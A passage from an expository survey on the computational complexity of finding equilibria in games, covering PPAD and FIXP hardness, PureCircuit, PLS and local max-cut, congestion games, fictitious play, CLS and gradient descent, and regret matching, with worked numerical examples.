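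Chen, Deng and Teng closed this gap in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). They proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-hard when ε is inverse-polynomial, meaning that it shrinks like 1 divided by a fixed power of the number of actions. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme would find such an equilibrium in polynomial time, so none can exist unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

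Their main change was to add dimensions instead of shrinking the cells. A 100-dimensional cube with 8 cells along each side has 2³⁰⁰ cells, as many as a three-dimensional cube with 2¹⁰⁰ along each side. The paths have as much room, but each cell is large, so locating one requires much less accuracy. Whether finding an equilibrium is still hard for a constant ε, such as 0.01, is a separate question.

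### Exact equilibria and FIXP

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, whether the equilibrium is exact or approximate. With three or more players, only the approximate version is PPAD-complete, because the exact probabilities can be irrational, as in Nash's poker game.

The gadgets provide a simpler example. One player, Bob, plays 1 with probability x. A copying gadget produces a second player with the same probability, and a multiplication gadget uses both to produce a third who plays 1 with probability x². Bob earns 1/2 for playing 1 and x² on average for playing 0. If x² were less than 1/2, he would always play 1, which would make x² equal to 1. If x² were more than 1/2, he would always play 0, which would make x² equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/√2, or about 0.707. Daskalakis and colleagues extend this to any polynomial that is negative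 at 0 and positive at 1, constructing a game in which one player's equilibrium probabilities are exactly the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1.

Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for such problems. It contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum, with rational constants. Nash's map is such a function because expected payoffs require only addition and multiplication, a player's gain from switching is the maximum of a difference and zero, and the final step is a division. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore in FIXP, and Etessami and Yannakakis proved that it is FIXP-complete for three or more players. If we allow only piecewise-linear functions, which never multiply two variables together, the fixed points can be rational and the resulting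 class is PPAD.

FIXP is probably much harder than PPAD. Even finding strategies whose probabilities are all within, say, 0.4 of those in some exact equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given limit. When Etessami and Yannakakis published their results, nobody knew whether this problem was even in NP. This hardness result doesn't apply to finding an ordinary approximate equilibrium, which need not be close to an exact one.

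### PureCircuit

Many recent hardness proofs start from a simpler problem than End-of-Line. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, introduced a problem about circuits that may contain loops. Each node must have the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ stands for any number strictly between 0 and 1. Every node is the output of exactly one gate, and two types of gate are enough:

| Gate | Inputs | Required outputs |
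|---|---|---|
| **NOR** | both 0 | 1 |
| | at least one 1 | 0 |
| | anything else | anything |
| **PURIFY** | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| | ⊥ | at least one output is 0 or 1 |

The task is to find values that satisfy every gate. For example, suppose a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOR gate has inputs v and w and output u. If u were 0, then v and w would both be 0, so the NOR gate would require u to be 1. If u were 1, then v and w would both be 1, so the NOR gate would require u to be 0. So u must be ⊥, and the PURIFY gate then requires at least one of v and w to be 0 or 1. Neither can be 1, and they can't both be 0, so one is 0 and the other is ⊥.

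Without PURIFY gates, we could solve any circuit by setting every node to ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues prove that PureCircuit is PPAD-complete, and that weakening the rules for either gate makes it solvable in polynomial time. To handle fragile values, their proof uses trees of PURIFY gates to make many copies of each input. At most one copy of each input can be ⊥, so most of the calculations are reliable, as in the averaging step above.

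The gates are easy to build from players because they need no mediators. In a NOR gate, the output player receives 1/2 for playing 1, and for playing 0 it receives 1 for each input player that plays 1. In a PURIFY gate, two players compare the input with different thresholds, such as 1/3 and 2/3. Each comparison is ambiguous only when the input equals its threshold. The input can't equal both thresholds, so at least one of the two players plays a single action with certainty.

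In the example, this gives a three-player game with one equilibrium, in which u plays 1 with probability 1/3, v with probability 1/2, and w never. These probabilities translate back to ⊥, ⊥ and 0, which is one of the solutions above. In general, the construction produces a polymatrix game. Earlier proofs often started from "generalised circuits", which have nine types of gate, including ones that must add numbers to within ε. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) also starts from PureCircuit to prove its hardness results, which concern games played over changing states.

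### Very simple games that are still hard

Games with simple payoffs can also be hard. Abbott, Kane and Valiant showed in 2005 that finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard in two-player win-lose games, where every payoff is 0 or 1. Chen, Deng and Teng allowed other payoffs and proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard, even for inverse-polynomial ε, when both payoff tables have at most 10 non-zero entries in each row and column.

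*The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) shows how far both restrictions can be combined while finding an equilibrium stays hard. A game is k-sparse if every row and every column of each player's payoff table has at most k non-zero entries. Win-lose games that are 2-sparse were already known to be solvable in polynomial time, and the paper proves that 3-sparse ones are PPAD-hard for inverse-polynomial ε. If each player has 1,000 actions, each payoff table in a 3-sparse win-lose game has a million entries, of which at most 3,000 are 1 and the rest are 0.

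Batziou and colleagues turn a PureCircuit problem into a polymatrix game in which each player's payoff depends on at most two others, and then compress it into a two-player game. An action that represents one of the polymatrix players has at most two non-zero entries from these interactions. A third non-zero entry makes the two players spread their probability evenly. For this entry, the proof replaces the very large payoffs of matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 8. Further steps reduce every payoff to 0 or 1 while keeping the game 3-sparse.

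### Why two-player zero-sum games are easy

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can find an equilibrium strategy without knowing what the other will do. Suppose the column player pays the row player these amounts:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 2 | −1 |
| **bottom** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player plays top with probability x, its expected payoff is 3x − 1 against left and 1 − 2x against right. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when the two are equal, at x = 2/5, which guarantees the row player an average payoff of 1/5. By the same reasoning, the column player can limit its average loss to 1/5 by playing left with probability 2/5. Neither player can then improve on 1/5, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

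For a game of any size, let Aᵢⱼ be the payment when the row player chooses i and the column player chooses j. The row player needs probabilities xᵢ that

maximise v, subject to Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program because the objective and all the constraints are linear. The column player has a similar program, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, the two players' best guarantees are always equal, as they were at 1/5. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

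The gadgets don't work in two-player zero-sum games because they need input players who can affect a mediator's payoff without affecting their own. In these games, anything that changes one player's payoff changes the other's by the opposite amount.

Adding a third player removes this obstacle. We can take any two-player game and add a player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The new game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria as the original, so finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is PPAD-hard.

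## PLS and the search for a local optimum

PLS, short for polynomial local search, is the class of problems of finding a local optimum, a solution that no small permitted change improves. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class in *How Easy Is Local Search?* (1988) to explain a gap between practice and theory. Programs that shorten a travelling salesman's route by changing a few legs at a time had always stopped quickly in published experiments, but nobody could prove that they always would. In games, the small change is one player switching to another action, and the local optima are pure equilibria.

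### The definition of PLS

In a PLS problem, every input has a finite set of solutions. Each solution has a numerical value and a set of neighbours, which are the solutions one small change away. Three polynomial-time procedures must exist:

- The first produces a solution to start from.
- The second checks whether something is a solution and computes its value.
- The third takes a solution and produces a neighbour with a better value, or reports that there is none.

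The standard local search algorithm runs the third procedure repeatedly. It must stop, because the value improves at every step and there are finitely many solutions. If the values are whole numbers between 0 and 1,000, it stops within 1,000 steps. It can take exponentially long only if the values cover an exponentially large range. This happens easily, since a weight with 50 binary digits can be as large as 10¹⁵.

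We can picture the solutions as vertices of a huge directed graph, with an edge from each solution to the better neighbour that the third procedure produces. The task is to find a vertex with no outgoing edge. The value of each solution measures our progress, which we have no way to measure in End-of-Line. But we can't retrace a path as we can in End-of-Line, because many edges may lead into the same vertex. Nobody knows whether PPAD contains PLS or PLS contains PPAD.

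Any local optimum counts as an answer. Finding the one that the standard algorithm reaches can be much harder, as Johnson and colleagues show with a problem based on satisfiability. Given a formula with n variables, they treat each assignment of true and false as a binary number s between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. The only neighbour of s is s − 1. The cost of s is 0 if the assignment satisfies the formula, and s otherwise. The algorithm starts at 2ⁿ − 1 and counts down until it reaches a satisfying assignment, or 0 if there is none. Predicting where it stops is NP-hard, because we could use the end point to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Finding some local optimum is trivial, however, because 0 is always one.

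The first problem that Johnson and colleagues proved PLS-complete is FLIP. Its input is a circuit, its solutions are the bit strings we can feed into the circuit, and the value of a string is the circuit's output, read as a binary number. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit.

### Local max-cut as a game

Most PLS-hardness proofs for games start from local max-cut. The input is a graph with a weight on each edge. A solution divides the nodes between two sides, and its value is the total weight of the edges between them. Moving one node to the other side gives a neighbouring solution. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that this problem is PLS-complete.

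Max-Cut becomes a game if each node is a player who chooses a side and earns the total weight of its edges to players on the other side. An edge's weight measures how much its two players want to avoid each other. When one player switches sides, only its own edges enter or leave the cut, so the weight of the cut changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A function with this property is called a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game.

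Suppose three players, A, B and C, all start on the left, with weights AB = 3, BC = 2 and AC = 1.

| | Left | Right | A earns | B earns | C earns | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | A, B, C | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C moves** | A, B | C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **A moves** | B | A, C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

A's move raises its own payoff by 2 and the cut by 2, even though C loses 1. Now nobody wants to move, because A would earn 1 instead of 3, B would earn 0 instead of 5, and C would earn 1 instead of 2. The number of moves depends on the order in which the players move. If B had moved at the start, the cut would have gone straight to 5. If B rather than A had moved after C, C would then have moved back, and the cut would have grown from 0 to 3 to 4 to 5.

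The players must move one at a time. If all three switched sides at once, they would still be on the same side and could keep switching forever. In *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, Yannakakis (2008) warns of the same problem in neural networks whose units update simultaneously.

A local optimum may also be far from the best cut. In a square with four edges of weight 1, putting two adjacent corners on each side gives a cut of 2. No single move improves it, but alternating the corners gives a cut of 4. Finding the largest cut is NP-hard.

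### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources from its own list of permitted sets. Each resource's delay depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on its resources. In a network congestion game, the resources are the edges of a network, and each player chooses a path from its origin to its destination.

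Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give an example with three players who all travel from S to T. They can go through X, through Y, or through X and then Y. The roads have these delays:

| Road | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S to X** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **X to T** | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **S to Y** | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| **Y to T** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
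| **X to Y** | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium. If n_r players use resource r, and d_r(k) is its delay with k users, his potential is

Φ = Σ_r [d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r)].

Suppose player A starts on the route through X and then Y, B goes through X, and C goes through Y. Two improving moves lead to an equilibrium:

| | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost | Total cost | Φ |
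|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 9 | 5 | 9 | 23 | 18 |
| **C switches to X** | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| **A switches to Y** | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

C saves 1 and Φ falls by 1, then A saves 2 and Φ falls by 2. The two changes always match because Φ is the total the players would pay if they joined the network one by one, each paying the delays at the moment it joined. The first user of a road would pay d(1), the second d(2), and so on. The total is the same in any order, so we can assume that the player about to switch joins last. Everyone else is already in the network, so this player pays its true cost. If it picks a different route, the others' payments stay the same, and Φ changes by exactly the change in its cost.

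Every selfish improvement therefore lowers Φ. Because there are finitely many combinations of routes, better-response play, in which players keep making improving moves one at a time and in any order, must end at a pure equilibrium. The potential doesn't measure the players' overall welfare. When C switches, B's cost rises by 3, and the total cost stays at 23 even though Φ falls.

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that potential games are essentially the same as congestion games. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that better-response play still stops if the potential moves in the same direction as the mover's payoff, but not necessarily by the same amount. They show that any PLS problem can be written as a potential game under this looser definition.

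### Pure equilibria are PLS-complete

Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is in PLS, with Φ as the value. To prove that it is PLS-hard, Savani translates local max-cut into a congestion game. Each edge of weight w becomes two resources, one for the left and one for the right, each with a delay of 0 for one user and w for two. A player who chooses the left uses the left-hand resources of all its edges, and likewise for the right. Its cost is therefore the total weight of its edges to players on its own side, so lowering this cost is the same as raising its payoff in the max-cut game. The triangle becomes a game with six resources, in which the two moves lower Φ from 6 to 3 and then to 1.

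Fabrikant and colleagues settled four versions of the problem:

| | Any sets of resources | Paths in a network |
|---|---|---|
| **All players have the same options** | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| **Players have different options** | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |

The general version is no easier when all players have the same options. We can add one new resource for each original player and include it in all of that player's sets. Every player may now choose any set, but a new resource has an enormous delay if more than one player uses it, so at equilibrium exactly one player takes each original player's role.

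The problem is easy when all n players in a network have the same origin and destination. We replace each road with n parallel lanes that each hold one player and have costs d(1), d(2), …, d(n). Delays never fall as traffic increases, so a minimum-cost flow of n players fills the lower-cost lanes of each road first, and its total cost is Φ. Standard algorithms find this flow in polynomial time. In the example, they would send two players through X and one through Y, at a cost of 15, without making any improving moves. The method fails if players have different destinations, because a flow doesn't distinguish between players. Yannakakis notes that this case is PLS-complete even when delays grow linearly with traffic.

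Local max-cut is hard because graphs can simulate circuits. Let the two sides of the cut represent 0 and 1. We connect a node g to two input nodes with edges of weight 2, and to a node fixed at 1 with an edge of weight 1. If both inputs are 0, g's edges to side 0 weigh 4 and its edge to side 1 weighs 1, so g goes on side 1. If at least one input is 1, the edges to side 1 weigh at least 3 out of 5, so g goes on side 0 and therefore acts as a NOR gate. Unlike the gadgets in the PPAD proof, g also influences its inputs, because an edge's weight counts equally for both of its ends. The weights must shrink from one gate to the next so that a gate's output can't change its inputs.

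Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, reduced FLIP to local Max-Cut on graphs in which no node has more than five edges. Finding a pure Nash equilibrium in a congestion game therefore remains PLS-complete even when no player uses more than five resources at a time.

PLS-hardness also appears in machine learning. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour in response, as spammers do when a filter changes. It shows that it is PLS-hard to find a classifier that cannot be improved by changing a single label.

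### Approximate pure equilibria

The hardness depends on weights of very different sizes, so an approximate equilibrium may be easy to find. Suppose we scale the weights in a max-cut game with n players so that no player can earn more than 1. Each edge in the cut counts toward two players' payoffs, so the total weight of the cut is at most n/2. If players move only when they gain more than ε, each move adds more than ε to that weight, so they reach an ε-approximate equilibrium in fewer than n/(2ε) moves. With 50 players and ε = 0.01, that is fewer than 2,500 moves.

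This standard barely constrains players whose edges are all light. A player who could earn at most 0.005 never has to move, even if it is earning nothing. A stricter definition compares the gain with the player's own cost. In an α-approximate pure equilibrium of a congestion game, no player can reduce its cost by more than a factor of α. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) reports that Skopalik and Vöcking proved that finding one is PLS-complete for every α > 1 if the delays can be arbitrary. But for linear delays, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one for any α above 2.

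### Exponentially long better-response play

The claim that every algorithm for a PLS-complete problem is slow depends on the unproved assumption that PLS contains hard problems. Showing that better-response play can be slow requires no such assumption. In the countdown problem, if the formula has no satisfying assignment, the only improving sequence from 2ⁿ − 1 passes through every number down to 0. With 50 variables, that takes about 10¹⁵ steps.

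An ordinary reduction from this problem to local max-cut might introduce shortcuts, so Schäffer and Yannakakis defined tight reductions, which rule them out. In a tight reduction, certain solutions of the new problem, including all its local optima, represent solutions of the original, and every original solution has a representative. If a sequence of improving moves leads from one representative to another without passing through a third, the two must represent either the same original solution or two solutions one improving step apart. A sequence in the new problem therefore can't be shorter than the shortest one in the original.

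Every PLS problem, including the countdown, has a tight reduction to local max-cut, so some graphs have starting positions from which every improving sequence is exponentially long, regardless of the order of moves. Fabrikant and colleagues show the same for all three PLS-complete versions in their table. Yannakakis writes that this can happen from most starting positions in neural networks, which have a closely related potential. Because the reductions are tight, finding an equilibrium that improving moves can reach from a given starting point is PSPACE-complete, as is finding the end of a particular path in End-of-Line.

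A problem can have exponentially long sequences of improving moves without being hard to solve. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, construct an example that we can read as a potential game. It has 2n + 1 players in a line, each with five actions, and each pair of neighbours receives a shared payoff that depends on their two actions. The first player also receives a payoff that depends only on its own action. From the starting position, only one improving move is available at each step, and the players reach an equilibrium after exactly 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 moves, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵ for 101 players. Yet a computer can find an equilibrium quickly by working along the line and recording, for each action of the current player, the best total so far.

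Local max-cut shows both kinds of difficulty as the number of edges per node grows:

| Most edges at any node | What is known |
|---|---|
| **3** | every improving sequence has at most about n² moves |
| **4** | some starting points allow only exponentially long sequences |
| **5** | PLS-complete |

Heimann and colleagues report that nobody knows whether the problem is PLS-complete with four edges per node. Elsässer and Tscheuschner also show that slight random changes to the weights make long sequences unlikely when nodes have few edges.

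In some congestion games, every sequence of improving moves is short. If n players each choose one of m servers, there are at most nm different delays, so we can replace each delay by its rank, from 1 for the shortest to at most nm for the longest, and calculate Φ from the ranks. A player who moves to a faster server also moves to a lower rank, which lowers Φ by at least 1. Φ can't exceed n²m because it is a sum of n ranks. With 100 players and 10 servers, better-response play therefore takes at most 100,000 moves. The argument fails when players choose paths, because the path with the smaller total delay may have the larger total rank.

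Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, extended the result to games in which each player's options are the bases of a matroid, such as all sets of three servers from a list or all the ways to connect a network without a loop. In these games, players who always switch to their best option reach an equilibrium in polynomially many moves. The matroid condition is the weakest restriction on players' options that guarantees this.

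### Payoff tables and compact descriptions

The PLS-hardness results depend on games having many players and a compact description. A max-cut game with fifty players has about 10¹⁵ states, but it takes at most 1,225 weights to describe. If the input were a full payoff table instead, even better-response play would finish in time polynomial in the input size, because it never visits the same cell twice.

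PPAD-hardness doesn't depend on a compact description, since Chen and Deng's proof applies to two-player payoff tables. In a two-player potential game with 1,000 actions each, a computer can find a pure equilibrium in moments by checking every cell. Other two-player games may have no pure equilibrium. The search is then for a mixed one, and each player could use any of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of actions. (Mixed equilibria of potential games, which include the pure ones, belong to the class CLS, the intersection of PPAD and PLS.)

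### Fictitious play

Even when a computer can solve a game quickly, players who follow a simple learning rule may take an extremely long time to reach equilibrium. One of the oldest such rules is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949. In the first round, each player picks any action. In every later round, each player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions, which means an action that would have earned the most in total over all previous rounds.

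These frequencies don't converge to an equilibrium in every game, but they do in two-player zero-sum games, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951, and in potential games, as Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996. Neither proof gave a polynomial limit on the number of rounds. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved that no such limit exists for potential games, even when there are two players who always receive the same payoff. With four actions each, their game looks like this:

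| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is the cell that pays 7. The players start in the bottom-left corner, which pays 1. If they took turns to make their best move, they would spiral inwards through the cells that pay 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and reach 7 in six moves. Fictitious play visits the same cells in the same order, but far more slowly:

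| Payoff of the cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First played in round** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 38 | 174 | 990 |

The delay occurs because the players take all past rounds into account. When they first play the cell with payoff 6, in round 174, column 2 would have earned the column player 815 over the previous rounds and column 3 nothing. From then on, column 3 would earn 7 per round and column 2 would earn 6, so column 3 catches up by only 1 per round and the column player stays with column 2 for another 816 rounds. Each wait is several times as long as the one before because the totals keep growing. The old rounds still count after round 990, and column 3 makes up 90% of the column player's history only after 9,890 rounds.

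With six actions each, and ties broken in favour of the lower-numbered action, the players first reach the equilibrium in round 4,577,014. For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows at least as fast as

4ⁿ × ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴,

which is about 3 × 10³⁰ for n = 20. This holds however the players break ties. If they choose their first actions at random, the bound on the average number of rounds is smaller by a factor of only n². Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't help either, unless the approximation is rough. Any sufficiently accurate one puts nearly all the probability on the best cell, which the players haven't yet tried. Meanwhile, anyone who can see the table can find this cell by looking for the largest of its 400 entries.

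Fictitious play can also be slow in two-player zero-sum games, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap, meaning the combined amount the two players could gain by switching strategy, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. At that rate, reducing the gap to a tenth would take about 100 times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the conjecture using a game with ten actions per player, in which the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. For every whole number k ≥ 2, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed a game in which the gap shrinks only like 1/t^(1/k). When k = 4, each player has 20 actions, and reducing the gap to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

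## CLS, gradient methods and games between teams

Every equilibrium of a potential game is a fixed point of Nash's map, and local search can find a pure one. If any equilibrium is acceptable, pure or mixed, finding one is therefore in both PPAD and PLS. The problems in both classes form the class CLS (continuous local search), which also describes what gradient descent can find. Finding an equilibrium is also in CLS for some games between two teams, but for others it is as hard as for games in general.

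### Gradient descent as two kinds of search

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, looks for a low point of a function f by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which f falls fastest. On a bounded region, such as a square or a cube, each step replaces the current point x by

Π(x − η∇f(x)),

where ∇f is the gradient (the list of f's derivatives), η is the step size, and Π returns any point that has left the region to the nearest point inside it. The method comes to rest at a first-order stationary point, also known as a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT point. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, every derivative must be zero there, except that a coordinate may sit at 0 or 1 if f could fall only by leaving the region.

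Such a point exists for two separate reasons. A gradient step is a continuous map from the region into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a point that the step doesn't move, which puts the search in PPAD. If the steps are small enough, each one also lowers f until the method stops, which puts the search in PLS, with f as the value to improve.

The game of chicken shows how this relates to equilibria. It is a potential game, and its potential Φ is 1 if exactly one driver stops and 0 otherwise. If the drivers stop with probabilities p and q, the expected potential is

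Φ = p + q − 2pq.

The derivative of Φ with respect to p is 1 − 2q, which is what the row driver gains by stopping instead of going. In every potential game, the derivatives of the potential match payoff differences in this way, so the potential's stationary points are the Nash equilibria. We can search for them by climbing Φ, which is the same as gradient descent on −Φ. With a step size of 0.1, two drivers who start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 reach the pure equilibrium p = 1, q = 0 after 13 steps. If they start at p = q = 0.6, they approach the mixed equilibrium instead, which is a saddle point of Φ. Neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone there, but Φ would rise if p increased and q decreased together.

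### The theorem that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined CLS in 2011. Its defining problem has two continuous functions on a cube as input. One, p, gives each point a value, and the other, g, proposes a next point. The task is to find a point x where the proposal lowers the value by no more than ε:

p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε.

CLS was conjectured to be smaller than the intersection of PPAD and PLS. The only known complete problems for the intersection were artificial ones that combined two unrelated inputs, such as an instance of End-of-Line and an instance of a PLS-complete problem, and accepted a solution to either.

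Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that finding a stationary point is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even when the region is a square. Since gradient descent is a special case of continuous local search (CLS), it follows that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS. The problem is only hard with at least two variables, because with one we can check the slope at the midpoint, keep a half of the interval that must contain a stationary point, and repeat.

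Their proof translates the artificial problem into a function f on the square. The PLS half of the problem is called Iter. In Iter, a program C sends each number from 1 to 2ⁿ either to itself or to a larger number, and it sends 1 to a larger number. The task is to find a number x that C sends to a larger number y, where C sends y to itself.

Fearnley and colleagues place the End-of-Line vertices along the diagonal of the square in numerical order and draw a path across the square for each edge. The function f has to rise or fall along these paths, but End-of-Line has no measure of progress to set the direction, so they use the order of the vertices. The function falls along an edge to a higher-numbered vertex and rises along an edge to a lower-numbered one. In the earlier 3-bit example, the path 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 is 0 → 5 → 3 → 6 in decimal, so f falls from 0 to 5, rises from 5 to 3 and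 falls again from 3 to 6. The path ends at 6, where a stationary point correctly marks a solution. But f also changes direction at 5 and 3, which creates stationary points that don't correspond to End-of-Line solutions.

At each of these turns, Fearnley and colleagues insert a region called a PLS-labyrinth, which encodes the Iter problem. Each number that C moves has its own path in the labyrinth. If C sends it to a number that C also moves, its path merges into that number's path. Otherwise the path stops and creates a stationary point. A stationary point in the labyrinth therefore gives a solution to Iter, and one elsewhere gives the end of an End-of-Line path. To complete the function, they fill in the space between grid points with smooth polynomials. This produces 101 kinds of small square, and they check that none contains an unwanted stationary point.

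Given any input of a PPAD-complete problem and any input of a PLS-complete one, a fast method for CLS would solve at least one of the two. CLS is also hard under the cryptographic assumption that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that their code reveals nothing beyond what they compute.

### Mixed equilibria of potential games

A mixed equilibrium can be easy to find even when a pure one is hard to find. In the max-cut game, where players try to be on the opposite side from their neighbours, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. But if everyone tosses a fair coin to choose a side, both sides give each player the same expected payoff, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

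In *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020), Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein showed that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in every congestion game unless all problems in CLS have polynomial-time algorithms. Their proof translates the problem of finding a fixed point of gradient descent on a square into a game in which all players have identical interests and the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on five players. It then translates that game into a congestion game.

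The result left open whether the problem stays hard when players interact only in pairs or must choose paths through a network. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that both versions are CLS-complete. The problem remains hard even for pairwise games with two actions per player, and for networks where the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic.

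They start from the problem of finding a stationary point of a quadratic function, which Fearnley and colleagues had proved CLS-complete in later work. The difficulty is that a quadratic function can contain squares, while the potential of a pairwise game contains only products of different players' probabilities. Suppose we want to minimise z² − 0.8z, whose only stationary point is z = 0.4. We could give two players copies x and y of z, and minimise

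2xy − 0.8x − 0.8y.

This is twice the original function when x = y, and x = y = 0.4 is stationary. However, the points x = 0, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 0 are also stationary, and there the two copies differ. As in the game of chicken, the players prefer to choose different values. No function of this type can avoid the problem entirely, because any function without squares has a minimum at a corner of the cube, and the original may have no stationary point at any corner.

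Anagnostides and colleagues therefore make the corners contain useful information. They introduce control variables and combine the two-copy function with a second encoding of the same problem, in which local search moves one grid step at a time. If some control variable is strictly between 0 and 1 at a stationary point, the copies give a solution. If all of them are 0 or 1, they describe a grid point that no single step improves, which also leads to a solution.

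### The role of accuracy

All these CLS-hardness results concern exact solutions or exponentially small errors. At moderate accuracy, gradient descent is fast. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1 and its gradient changes no faster than the point moves. Away from the boundary, a gradient step with step size 1 lowers f by at least half the gradient's squared length. While that length exceeds ε, each step lowers f by more than ε²/2, so gradient descent takes fewer than 2/ε² such steps.

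For ε = 0.01, this is 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables. For ε = 10⁻¹⁵, it is 2 × 10³⁰, even though writing down such an ε takes only about 50 bits. This is why Fearnley and colleagues call the exponentially small error in their proof "a necessary evil". Errors this small still matter if we want an exact equilibrium. In quadratic problems, we can round a sufficiently accurate stationary point to an exact one in polynomial time, so an efficient method for exponentially small errors would also find exact equilibria.

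If agents in a potential game only need to be within 1% of their best payoffs, they can get there by climbing the potential in small steps, and CLS-hardness does not prevent this. Other learning rules may or may not get them there.

### Regret matching in potential games

In regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, a player keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the player actually did. The player then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If two actions have totals of 3 and 1 and the others are negative, the player chooses the first with probability 3/4 and the second with 1/4. A variant called regret matching⁺ resets every negative total to zero after each round, and was a central component of several AI systems that made breakthroughs in poker.

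Whether regret matching converges to Nash equilibria in potential games was an open question for two decades. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, found that the small difference between the two versions has a huge effect:

| Rule | Rounds to reach an approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Regret matching⁺** | at most about 1/ε⁴ in any potential game |
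| **Regret matching** | exponentially many in some two-player games with m actions each, even when ε shrinks only polynomially in m |

The slow games give both players the same payoff, and they are slow even if the players start by choosing uniformly at random. The cause is similar to that of the delay in fictitious play. If an action's total has fallen to −1,000 and the action would now earn 0.5 more per round than the current strategy, a player who uses regret matching ignores it for another 2,000 rounds. With regret matching⁺, the total would be zero and the player would start using the action in the next round. In the games that Anagnostides and colleagues construct, each wait is much longer than the one before.

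Regret matching⁺ has no step size to adjust, and at first it can overshoot badly. But its accumulated regrets grow while the players are far from equilibrium. Once these totals are large, a single round's payoffs barely change the proportions between them, so the strategies move in small steps and the potential rises. If the totals stay bounded, the limit on the number of rounds needed to reach an ε-equilibrium improves to about 1/ε².

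Even in the slow version, the average of the players' joint play is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after about 1/ε² rounds. This means that no player could have gained more than ε per round by committing to one fixed action. In the same games, the players' strategies can take exponentially many rounds in 1/ε to approach a Nash equilibrium. Low regret therefore does not guarantee that players will get close to a Nash equilibrium quickly, even when their interests are identical.

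### Min-max problems

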